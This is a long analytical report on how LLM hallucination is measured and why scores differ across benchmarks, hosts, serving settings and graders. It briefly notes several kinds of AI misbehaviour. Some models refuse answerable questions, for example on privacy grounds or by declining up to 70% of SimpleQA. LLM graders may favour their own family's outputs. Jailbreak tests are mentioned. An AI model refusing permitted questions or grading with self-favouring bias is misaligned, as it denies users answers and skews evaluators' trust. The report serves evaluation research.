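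In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of conversations about Korean finance. They used language models to write accurate conversations of four to eight turns from real financial documents, with ten retrieved passages for each turn. They then planted errors, for example by changing a number or by replacing the passages with similar ones that didn't contain the answer. The benchmark measures how well models detect these errors, so its scores don't show how often models make them.

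Half of the 808 test items contain a planted error, which makes detectors look more precise than they would be in most products. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the best combined score for precision and recall in the main test, caught 84% of the errors, and 88% of its alerts were right. If only 22% of responses contained errors and the detector worked equally well on them, only about 68% of its alerts would be right, because there would be more good responses to flag by mistake.

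The 22% comes from Cho and colleagues' data on a real financial chatbot. Human assessors reviewed 2,265 of its responses in an internal field test and flagged 960 for various errors. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged responses and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations. Applying that share to all 960 gives about 495 hallucinations, or 21.9% of the responses.

That estimate assumes the inspected responses were typical of the flagged ones. The confirmed cases alone make up 9.9% of all responses, and if every uninspected flagged response were also a hallucination, the rate would be 33%. Any hallucinations the assessors failed to flag would add to the rate.

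The confirmed cases also show what went wrong.

| Type of error | Share of the 224 cases |
|---|---|
| Added something the passages didn't support | 37% |
| Answered although the passages didn't contain the answer | 29% |
| Contradicted the passages or the earlier conversation | 20% |
| Gave an irrelevant answer | 9% |
| Refused although the answer was there | 5% |

Many researchers would not call a refusal a hallucination. Without refusals, the estimated rate is about 21%.

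Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash write their own responses to the benchmark's questions. Only 35 of the 808 responses (4.3%) contradicted the passages, added unsupported claims or were irrelevant. By the field-test estimate, about 14% of the real chatbot's responses had one of these faults. The models, questions and graders differed, so the gap can't be attributed to retrieval alone. But a benchmark that usually supplies the right passage removes one source of error that affects real chatbots.

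### Whether closed-book knowledge still matters

Developers disagree about how much a closed-book score matters for a product that can search. One argument against it is that most ChatGPT users never see a version without browsing. The results for o3 and gpt-5-thinking support this view. They were almost equally accurate on SimpleQA without search, but with browsing on, gpt-5-thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong on LongFact's questions about people and places, compared with 5.1% for o3, according to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*.

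However, many applications don't use browsing, and those that do still need some knowledge to search well. In the plane crash question, for example, a tool has to identify a negligence case before it can look up the right law. If a tool fails and the model doesn't report the failure, the model can answer only from memory. Human Progress reports that in a test of literature reviews, GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong when it had no internet access.

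A model can also rely on what it learned in training instead of the retrieved document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a model may have seen far more text about a general legal rule than about an exception to it. It may then follow the general rule even when the retrieved document describes the exception.

A model's own knowledge can help a search product, even if a closed-book score is a poor way to choose one. How much that knowledge matters depends largely on how often the application answers without searching. Suppose an assistant built on gpt-5-thinking gets questions like SimpleQA's and searches for 90% of them. If it gets 5% of those wrong, and 40% of the rest, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. Nearly half of its errors come from the 10% of questions it answers from memory.

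## How the same model behaves differently across hosts and settings

The software around a model partly determines how often an assistant searches before it answers, as well as much else about its replies. Many hosts (companies that run models and sell access to them) offer the same open-weight model under the same name, and customers send it prompts through an API, an interface between programs. Two hosts can return different answers from identical weights because each request passes through many layers of serving software, which can differ between hosts.

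| Layer | What it does | How it could change factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Chooses a model or server | A weaker model answers |
| System prompt and template | Adds instructions and formats the conversation | Instructions encourage guessing, or bad formatting confuses the model |
| Context management | Drops text that is old or too long | The model makes up details it can no longer see |
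| Reasoning effort | Limits how long the model reasons | The model catches fewer of its own mistakes |
| Sampling | Picks each word from the model's probabilities | The software picks an unlikely, wrong word |
| Numerical precision | Rounds the model's numbers | Rounding puts a wrong word ahead of the right one |
| Inference software | Runs the model for many users at once | A bug distorts the probabilities |
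| Output parsing | Turns the model's text into tool calls | A search fails, so the model answers from memory |
| Filters | Block or replace text | A refusal replaces a false answer, or the model loses a good source |

Much of the evidence on these layers comes from tests of mathematics, coding and tool use, which are only indirect evidence about hallucination.

### Routing

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models. According to OpenAI, the fast gpt-5-main answered most ChatGPT questions and the slower gpt-5-thinking answered the harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limits, mini versions of the models answered instead.

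On SimpleQA without web access, the mini version of gpt-5-thinking gives fewer wrong answers than the full model, but also far fewer right ones. A user switched to the mini version after reaching the usage limit could therefore see a different hallucination rate on similar questions, even though the product's name stays the same.

The router also affects error rates on everyday prompts, where OpenAI found errors in 9.6% of gpt-5-main's claims and 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's. If the router chose at random and both models wrote equally long replies, sending 20% of requests to gpt-5-thinking would give a combined rate of 8.6%, and sending 60% would give 6.5%. The real router sends harder requests to the slower gpt-5-thinking, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Developers can call gpt-5-thinking through the API without the router.

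Routers can also malfunction. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three bugs that had made Claude's replies worse over the previous weeks. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. After a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The bug was much rarer on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

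If a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too. The worse replies would therefore have clustered in certain conversations, and an average over all users would understate the problem for the people affected. Anthropic reports a general loss of quality but gives no hallucination rate.

### Prompts, templates and lost context

An instruction to guess can multiply a model's wrong answers, as it did for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. Instructions about style can also hurt performance. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that in April 2026 the company told its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and scores on one of them were 3% lower with the instruction.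 Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

That evidence is about coding. A length limit could increase or reduce factual errors, since a shorter reply contains fewer claims but has less room for caveats.

Another change to Claude Code caused the model to lose context. Anthropic meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. But a bug made the software keep deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. If software dropped a user's document or correction in the same way, the model might make up what was missing. Neither change affected Anthropic's API, so a benchmark run through the API would have missed both problems.

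Before a model can reply, the software uses a chat template to combine the instructions, the conversation and the list of tools into one text, with markers that separate the speakers. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how badly a template fault can affect tool calling. An engineer used vLLM, which is open-source software for running models, to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a test of 4,000 requests, the engineer's setup produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's own API.

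One cause was a setting that the template used but didn't formally declare. vLLM ignored it as a security precaution, so the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model often continued the text instead of replying. vLLM also converted empty messages into a different data format, and the template pasted the resulting code into the prompt. After Moonshot corrected the template, the same test produced 1,007 valid calls.

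### Reasoning effort and sampling

Hosts sometimes ignore the reasoning effort a customer requests. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a case on Microsoft's Azure. Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics exam and requested high effort. The model scored 93.3% on most hosts but 80.0% on Azure, which was running an old version of vLLM that processed every request at medium effort.

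Such a fault could raise the hallucination rate of some models but not others. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 did worse at medium effort than at high, while Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well at both. Fan and colleagues also found that turning reasoning on affected models differently. GPT-5's average hallucination rate across the four fields fell from 71.8% to 64.8%, while the rate for DeepSeek's model went from 75.8% to 76.8%. On short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning on, while the DeepSeek models abstained less.

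Default settings matter because most people keep them. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium in March 2026, partly because long pauses made the program look frozen. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, and the company reversed the change in April.

Fan and colleagues found that temperature had almost no effect on average hallucination rates, measured without web search. Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens (words or pieces of words), based on the probabilities the model calculates. At zero it always picks the most likely token, which a developer might expect to reduce hallucination.

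| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | Not tested | 59.6% |

Rates for single fields varied a little more. In law, GLM-4.7's rate was lowest at a temperature of 0.6 (64.6%) and highest at 1 (69.4%), so it did not rise steadily with temperature. Fan and colleagues also cite a clinical study by Omar and colleagues (2025), which found that a temperature of zero did not significantly reduce hallucinations.

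Changing the temperature can change a model's individual answers without changing its average accuracy. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the right answer on one question and 40% on another, with the remaining probability on a single wrong answer in each case. At temperature 0, it always gets the first question right and the second wrong. At temperature 1, it gets the first right 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. Its expected accuracy over the two questions is 50% at both temperatures.

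Temperature can still matter when a host uses settings far from those the developer intended. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published in April 2026, users of Kimi K2 Thinking had reported odd benchmark scores, many of them caused by wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1 when the model reasons. Google likewise advises against lowering Gemini 3's temperature, because the model may start to loop. These reports concern general quality, not hallucination specifically, but HalluHard's two models are too few to rule out an effect on hallucination elsewhere.

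### Precision, batching and bugs

Hosts can save memory and money by storing a model's weights with fewer digits, which is called quantization. The rounding shifts the model's probabilities slightly. If the right year has a probability of 31% and a wrong one 30%, a small shift can make the wrong year more likely. Such near-ties are probably more common for obscure facts than for familiar ones, so quantization might raise the error rate on SimpleQA more than on everyday questions.

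Moonshot checks hosts with a mathematics exam that requires long answers, partly because it believes short benchmarks miss damage from quantization. If so, SimpleQA's brief answers are a poor way to check a host's numerical precision. But a mathematics exam can't replace a factual test, because a host could pass it while serving a model that has lost some obscure facts.

Computers also round during calculations. With three significant digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Servers process users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. The exact wording of a reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

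*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, measured how much one model's replies to the same prompt varied at temperature zero. Researchers gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true. The researchers didn't count false replies, so the experiment doesn't show whether the hallucination rate varied.

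With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version in SGLang, another program for running models.

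Random differences of this kind should largely cancel out over thousands of questions. They cause more trouble when a developer investigates a single complaint, because the developer may resend the user's question, get a correct answer and wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

Bugs can make errors more frequent, as well as change which answers are wrong. The second bug in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English reply. The third affected the step that shortlists the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, it could leave out the most probable one. If that token were the correct year in a date, the model would have to write something else. Anthropic gives no count of factual errors from either bug.

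Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the loss of quality that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It decided to run quality checks continuously on its live systems. Its evaluations also failed at first to reproduce the Claude Code problems of 2026.

### Tool calls and filters

To run a search, a model writes a tool call in a set format that the host's software has to recognize. In the Kimi K2 test, vLLM required each call to have an identifier like "functions.search:2". When the model wrote "search:2", vLLM discarded the whole call. Even after the template fixes, 318 of 1,325 attempted calls failed. Some named tools that the current request didn't offer, which is a hallucination about tools rather than facts. Moonshot's own API prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can choose.

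Moonshot AI runs the same test on other companies that host its models. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results from November 15, 2025, again for 4,000 requests per host. The last column is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall to measure how closely a host's decisions about when to call a tool match those of Moonshot's API.

| Host of Kimi K2 0905 | Tool calls attempted | Calls in a valid format | Match with Moonshot's API |
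|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

When Moonshot repeated the test on its own API, the results matched only 84% of the time on average, so a match of 80% is close to normal. Nebius attempted about half as many calls as Moonshot, and more than a quarter of Together's calls had faulty formatting. The hosts may have fixed these problems since then.

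These tests measure tool use, but a failed search can lead to a factual error. The assistant in the earlier example searches for 90% of its questions. It gets 5% of those wrong and 40% of the ones it answers from memory, for an overall error rate of 8.5%. If 24% of its searches failed on some host, about the share of calls that failed in the vLLM test, and it answered those questions from memory, the error rate would rise to 16.1% (0.684 × 5% + 0.316 × 40%). Software that retried failed calls would avoid most of the increase.

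A filter that replaces false replies with refusals can lower the measured hallucination rate without making the model more accurate, because the refusals count as abstentions. Security measures can also limit what the model reads. After GPT-5 uses a connector, which links it to private data such as a user's email, OpenAI lets it browse only stored copies of web pages, so that an attacker can't extract the data. Those copies may be out of date, so a question about a current price could get a worse answer after the model has read the user's email.

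### Score differences between hosts

Customers usually see only the combined effect of these layers. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organization Epoch AI, measures this effect for several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI changed only the host and averaged four runs for each. Scores differed between hosts for every model, and Epoch AI calls the choice of host the biggest source of variation in evaluation results. The hosts did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the more established Qwen3.

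Changing the prompt and temperature had less effect. Scores for gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80% across those settings, but with only 198 questions, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

Some hosts returned empty or incomplete replies, and some allowed shorter replies than they advertised. When a request produced an error, Epoch AI retried it up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. This scoring is reasonable for comparing hosts, but an empty reply contains no false statement, so a hallucination test should count it separately. The differences in GPQA scores therefore reflect reliability as well as accuracy, and don't measure differences in hallucination.

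The Artificial Analysis exam that exposed Azure's fault shows how large the gap between hosts can be. Its lowest score, 36.7%, came from CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed versions of models. The scores also changed quickly after Willison first reported them on August 15, 2025. By August 20, Azure's score had risen from 80.0% to 93.3% after its fix, while Amazon's had fallen from 83.3% to 80.0%.

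### Checking which model a host is running

A customer who suspects that a host has altered a model can compare its replies with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts to both and collects about ten replies per prompt from each. Replies from a single model vary too, so the test compares the differences between the two groups with the differences within each group:

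distance = S(trusted, trusted) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(trusted, host)

Here S is the average similarity between two replies to the same prompt, measured by how many positions contain the same character or token. If the host runs the same model with the same settings, the distance should be close to zero. To judge whether a larger distance is due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and see how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart.

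In simulations, the test typically caught quantized or watermarked models 77% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 combinations of host and Llama model, from nine companies. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed more than a different model's outputs would have. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the output. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested.

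Outputs can differ without being less accurate. On coding tasks, the difference between two model versions' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. Gao and colleagues also print replies to a prompt about a book of interviews with horror filmmakers. Three replies from Perplexity's version all give the publisher as St. Martin's Press and the year as 1988, while the publishers and years vary among replies from the original weights. This difference in variety helps the test flag the host, regardless of which details are true.

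*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time. The rate was usually about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate on unaltered models. Differences in inference software could also make it flag reputable hosts by mistake. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes an alternative that ranks a host's replies among those of a trusted copy. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread.

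Such tests are also useful when no trusted copy exists. A deployer can save a sample of replies from a closed model and compare new replies with that sample every few weeks. If the test finds a change, the deployer should measure the hallucination rate again, because it may have gone up or down.

### What to record

The GPT-5 system card warns that its scores for older models such as o3 come from the latest versions and may differ from the scores at launch. Anyone who wants to repeat a hallucination test needs to know exactly what the testers ran.

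| Item | Details to record |
|---|---|
| Version | The model's full version name and, for open-weight models, the versions of the weights, template and inference software |
| Host | The company that ran the model, the API used, and any reseller or router in between |
| Date | The first and last day of testing |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, temperature and other sampling settings, length limits, tools, filters, and numerical precision if known |
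| Prompts | The full system prompt, tool descriptions and user messages, including any text added automatically |
| Failures | The number of empty, incomplete or failed replies, the number of retries, and how the testers scored them |

The record should include settings that testers left at their defaults, since a host can change those without notice. Fan and colleagues, for example, list each model's reasoning effort and say when it was the default. They also report using a temperature of zero for most models and the default for Gemini and for the GPT models, which don't let users change it.

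Even with all these details, a second test may produce different replies, especially if the host has since changed its router or fixed a bug. Testers should therefore run each question several times and save the replies, so that others can grade the same text and see how much the results vary.

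## Why hallucination scores of different models are hard to compare

A benchmark can overstate every model's hallucination rate and still rank the models correctly. If its questions triple each model's error rate, the model that makes the fewest errors in deployment still gets the best score. A buyer who only wants to choose between models would then not need to know their true rates.

Rankings become unreliable when the grader's error rates differ from model to model. Suppose model X makes errors in 10% of its answers and model Y in 20%, and a grader catches 90% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct answers. The measured rates are 13.5% for X and 22% for Y, which are both too high but still rank X ahead. If the grader instead flags 15% of X's correct answers because of their style, X's measured rate rises to 22.5% and Y ranks ahead.

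SimpleQA distorts error rates by different amounts even for models from the same company. Four OpenAI models had SimpleQA error rates between 3.6 and 8.9 times their error rates on ChatGPT prompts. Models from different companies also differ in how readily they abstain, how much they write and which search tools they use.

### Different thresholds for abstaining

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) reports OpenAI's tests of Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and four OpenAI models, including o3 and o4-mini. Two of the tests, SimpleQA and the Person Hallucinations Test, measured hallucination without browsing. For the latter, OpenAI requested facts about real people, such as a birth date or a short biography, and checked the replies against Wikidata,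 a public database.

The Claude models declined up to 70% of the SimpleQA questions and so gave few wrong answers. OpenAI's models attempted nearly every question and gave more right answers, but also many more wrong ones. The two Claude models hallucinated much less than o3 per question, but about as often per attempted answer, because their ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same as o3's.

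Results for entertainment and music, the hardest topic, show the same problem within one family. The last two rows follow from the first two.

| Entertainment and music questions | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 81% | 62% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 25% | 50% |
| Right, as a share of all questions | 5% | 19% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 14% | 19% |

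Sonnet 4 has the lower hallucination rate per question, yet three-quarters of its answers were wrong, compared with half of Opus 4's.

OpenAI argues that so many refusals limit Claude's usefulness, and that its own models may have struggled because it trained them for use with a browsing tool. Claude also refused some questions for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Asked where the Indian YouTuber Dhruv Rathee got married, Opus 4 correctly named the building, while Sonnet 4 declined on privacy grounds. Such a refusal lowers the hallucination rate but doesn't show whether the model can recognize gaps in its knowledge.

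### Error rate against share answered

Evaluators can separate a model's knowledge from its caution by measuring its error rate at several levels of caution. They need a confidence score for each answer, such as a probability included in the model's output or the share of repeated attempts that produce the same answer. They compute the error rate for the most confident 20% of answers, the most confident 40%, and so on, and plot it against the share of questions answered. This plot is usually called a risk–coverage curve.

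Here is an invented example with 100 questions. Model B declines 60 of them.

| Questions answered, most confident first | Model A wrong | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 (10%) | 5 (25%) |
| 40 | 8 (20%) | 14 (35%) |
| 60 | 18 (30%) | Declined |
| 100 | 50 (50%) | Declined |

An ordinary benchmark report would list hallucination rates of 50% per question for A and 14% for B. But when each answers 40 questions, A makes fewer mistakes. A developer who can withhold low-confidence answers should prefer A, while one who can't might prefer B.

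The SimpleQA runs by Kalai and colleagues give some measured points on such curves. With no instruction about guessing, GPT-5-mini answered 37% of the questions and got 57% of those answers wrong, while o4-mini answered 97% and got 79% wrong. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to guess, it answered 98.5% and got 78% wrong. The two models are almost equally accurate when they answer nearly everything, despite the large gap between their per-question error rates without the instruction. GPT-5-mini also tended to decline questions it would have got wrong, since declining at random would have left the error rate among its answers at about 78%.

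A curve depends on how the evaluator measures confidence, and a method that works well for one model may work poorly for another. Two models' curves can also cross, and then the better model depends on how many questions the product has to answer.

### Settings that don't match

On HalluHard, turning on web search reverses the order of GPT-5.2-thinking and Claude Opus 4.5. Changing the reasoning effort can also reverse it. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning off did slightly worse than Opus 4.5 at medium effort, but GPT-5.2 did far better when both models were set to low effort. Setting both to "low" doesn't make the test equal, because each company decides how much computation "low" means.

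Some settings have no equivalent in other models. Fan and colleagues left Gemini out of the comparison with search because their grader couldn't open the links that Google's search service returned. They also left out the open-weight models, whose APIs have no built-in search, so their ranking with search covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. They could have tested the models fairly by giving them all the same search tool, but the results might not have reflected how well the products work, because many customers use the developer's own search tool.

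OpenAI had a similar problem in the cross-evaluation. Its GPT models accept instructions in a "developer message" as well as a system message, while Claude accepts only a system message. On a test of whether users could talk a math tutor into giving away the answer, adding the developer message raised GPT-4.1's score above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98. OpenAI used only the system message for its comparison, which made the test more even but less like how developers use its models.

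Leaderboards often list a model at its highest effort setting. At that setting, Claude Fable 5.2 takes almost four minutes to start answering and costs $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis' main index, according to the site's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. A company with a live support chat would have to choose a faster setting, where the model might rank quite differently.

### Answers of different lengths

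The Person Hallucinations Test fails a reply for a single wrong detail, which favors models that write less. When OpenAI asked for a short biography of the sculptor Sarah Fisher Ames, including her birth name, o3 also supplied dates, places and an account of her busts of Abraham Lincoln, and an error in any of these would have failed the reply. A model that gave only the birth name would have been much less likely to fail, and Opus 4 could not fail because it declined to answer.

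Claim-level rates have the opposite weakness, because a model can lower its rate by padding its answers with safe claims. HalluHard's limit of five claims per reply makes the models more comparable, but the number of checkable claims still varies. The legal answers at low effort yielded 1,449 for GPT-5.2 and 1,184 for Opus 4.5, out of a possible 1,500.

Another approach is to adjust the score for length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for HealthBench, which grades answers about health against lists of criteria. HealthBench isn't a hallucination test, and longer answers have an advantage on it because they can meet more criteria. OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gives shorter answers a corresponding bonus.

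| Model | Average length in characters | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

The adjustment moves Astra from third place to first. With a penalty half as large, Terra would still lead, by about 0.2 points. The order of these models therefore depends on how heavily the evaluator penalizes long answers.

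### Questions chosen from one family's mistakes

Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 40 that both get wrong. The models are equally accurate. If a tester keeps only the questions that the first model got wrong, the first model's error rate on the new test is 100% and the second's is 40%. If the tester keeps the 160 questions that either model got wrong, both have an error rate of 62.5%. This test is still unrealistically hard, but it's fair to both models.

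SimpleQA's selection method may therefore put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against Claude, but the scores don't measure how large that disadvantage is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower than GPT-4o, and it might have been further behind on a neutral set of questions. FACTS avoids this problem by filtering questions with models that it doesn't rank.

The way test conversations are selected can also exaggerate a company's progress. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by one of its earlier models. Because these conversations were selected for the earlier models' failures and not for Astra's, some of Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol could come from the selection. OpenAI also measures how often a model repeats the exact error that the user flagged. Selection affects this measure even more, since a new model may avoid the old error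 but make a different one.

### Graders

The same grader can treat similar replies differently. In the cross-evaluation, one question asked for the title of the second video uploaded to YouTube. Neither Opus 4 nor Sonnet 4 named a video. Opus 4 replied that the video was hard to identify, partly because some early videos had been deleted, and the grader marked this correct. Sonnet 4 replied that it had no reliable information, and the grader counted this as a refusal. Grader errors also affected one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which measure resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for those errors.

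A grader may also favor answers from models in its own family. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng titled *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Such a preference can have little effect on SimpleQA scores, because the grader compares a short reply with a reference answer. It can have more effect on HalluHard, where GPT-5-mini judges whether a long document supports a claim.

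As HalluHard's grader, GPT-5-mini was not lenient with itself, flagging almost 93% of its own claims in both research and medicine. But it could be strict with every model and still be slightly stricter with Claude. The human check of the grader covered only ten answers, too few to detect such a difference. Evaluators could look for one by regrading a sample with models from other companies and by having people check the same number of replies from each model.

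### Prompt multiplicity

Small changes to a prompt can alter which answers a benchmark counts as hallucinations, even when the overall score stays the same. Ganesh and colleagues, who call this prompt multiplicity, measured it with 16 open models on eight benchmarks, using multiple-choice questions so they wouldn't need a model to grade the answers. They shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT, a medical test, and the worked examples before each question on TruthfulQA. On Wiki-FACTOR, they used software to reword the text.

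Ganesh and colleagues define ambiguity as the share of questions on which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers. For a single question, self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen versions lead to the same answer. If nine out of ten versions lead to option A and one to option B, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. They treat a question as stable at 0.8 or above, so this one counts as stable. With a split of eight to two, self-consistency would be 0.68 and the question would count as unstable.

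The results for two Llama models on Med-HALT show why accuracy isn't enough.

| Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 0.4 points | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 0.2 points | 31.0% |

A leaderboard would rank the basic and Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B equally, but the basic version changed its answer on about twice as many questions. One Med-HALT question concerns a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. The basic version gave different answers when the order of the options changed, while the Instruct version kept choosing tetracycline, which is wrong and carries known risks in pregnancy. A developer could catch the inconsistent answers by asking twice, but would need an outside source to catch the repeated wrong one. Ganesh and colleagues found that four common hallucination detection methods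 track consistency better than correctness.

Retrieval added some instability of its own, because rewording a question could bring up a different document.

These models are old and fairly small, and the study doesn't cover free-form answers. Ambiguity tends to rise with the number of prompt versions, so figures from studies that tried different numbers of versions aren't comparable. Shuffling alone would seldom reverse a clear ranking, because the average scores barely moved, but it does make any list of the specific questions a model hallucinates on much less trustworthy.

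### Differences due to chance

Suppose model A gets 60 of 200 questions wrong (30%) and model B gets 52 wrong (26%). The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the evaluator drew a new set of similar questions. For an error rate p on n questions, it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

which is 3.2 points for A and 3.1 for B. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.2² + 3.1²), or about 4.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so A's true error rate could be anywhere from about 5 points lower than B's to 13 points higher.

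When both models answer the same questions, the evaluator can get a more precise result by comparing them question by question. Let b be the number that only A gets wrong and c the number that only B gets wrong. The difference in error rates is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If both models fail on 44 questions, then b is 16 and c is 8. The difference is still 4 points, but its standard error falls to 2.4 and the interval runs from about −1 to 9 points, which still isn't enough to say which model is better. If the proportions stayed the same, about 285 questions would be just enough for the interval to exclude zero, compared with about 970 if each model answered its own set. Readers can't do the paired calculation if a developer publishes only the two totals.

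Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. HalluHard's 1,500 claims per field come from 100 conversations, and claims in the same conversation probably tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the 1,500 claims carry as much information as 1,500 / (1 + 14 × 0.1) = 625 independent ones. The standard error of a 35% rate then rises from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points.

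### Leaderboards that disagree

Three leading models from late 2025 have scores on both SimpleQA and HalluHard. The SimpleQA figures come from Kalai and colleagues, and none of the models had web search.

| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | HalluHard average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 64.8% with reasoning, 71.8% without |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 60.0% |

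On SimpleQA, Opus 4.5 ranks last by most right answers but second by fewest wrong answers. It ranks first on HalluHard, which also counts errors. The FACTS closed-book test, which counts right answers, puts it well behind GPT-5. Much of the disagreement comes from what the tests count, since GPT-5 beats Opus 4.5 on both measures of right answers and loses to it on both measures of errors.

Nearly all of Opus 4.5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro on HalluHard comes from programming, where their hallucination rates are 25.7% and 31.7% respectively. In law, research and medicine, the two models are within about a percentage point of each other, so HalluHard gives no reason to prefer either for a product that answers medical questions.

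Newer models also rank differently depending on the score used, even within a single benchmark. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience by both accuracy and net score, but 15th by hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis calculates from the questions a model misses.

### What the laboratories report

In August 2025, OpenAI's reports on GPT-5 included tests of long answers with browsing on. In an OpenAI chart, hallucination rates range from 0.6% to 5.7% across five models and three sets of prompts. By September 2026, the GPT-6 Astra system card used a different measure, the share of replies in user-flagged conversations that contained any factual error. OpenAI warns that it expects these error rates to be much higher than those in production, and it compares Astra only with its own models.

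Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complain that the card gives "barely any details" about this test, not even the number of items. Without that number, readers can't calculate a standard error from the published rates. OpenAI also revised Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the original test.

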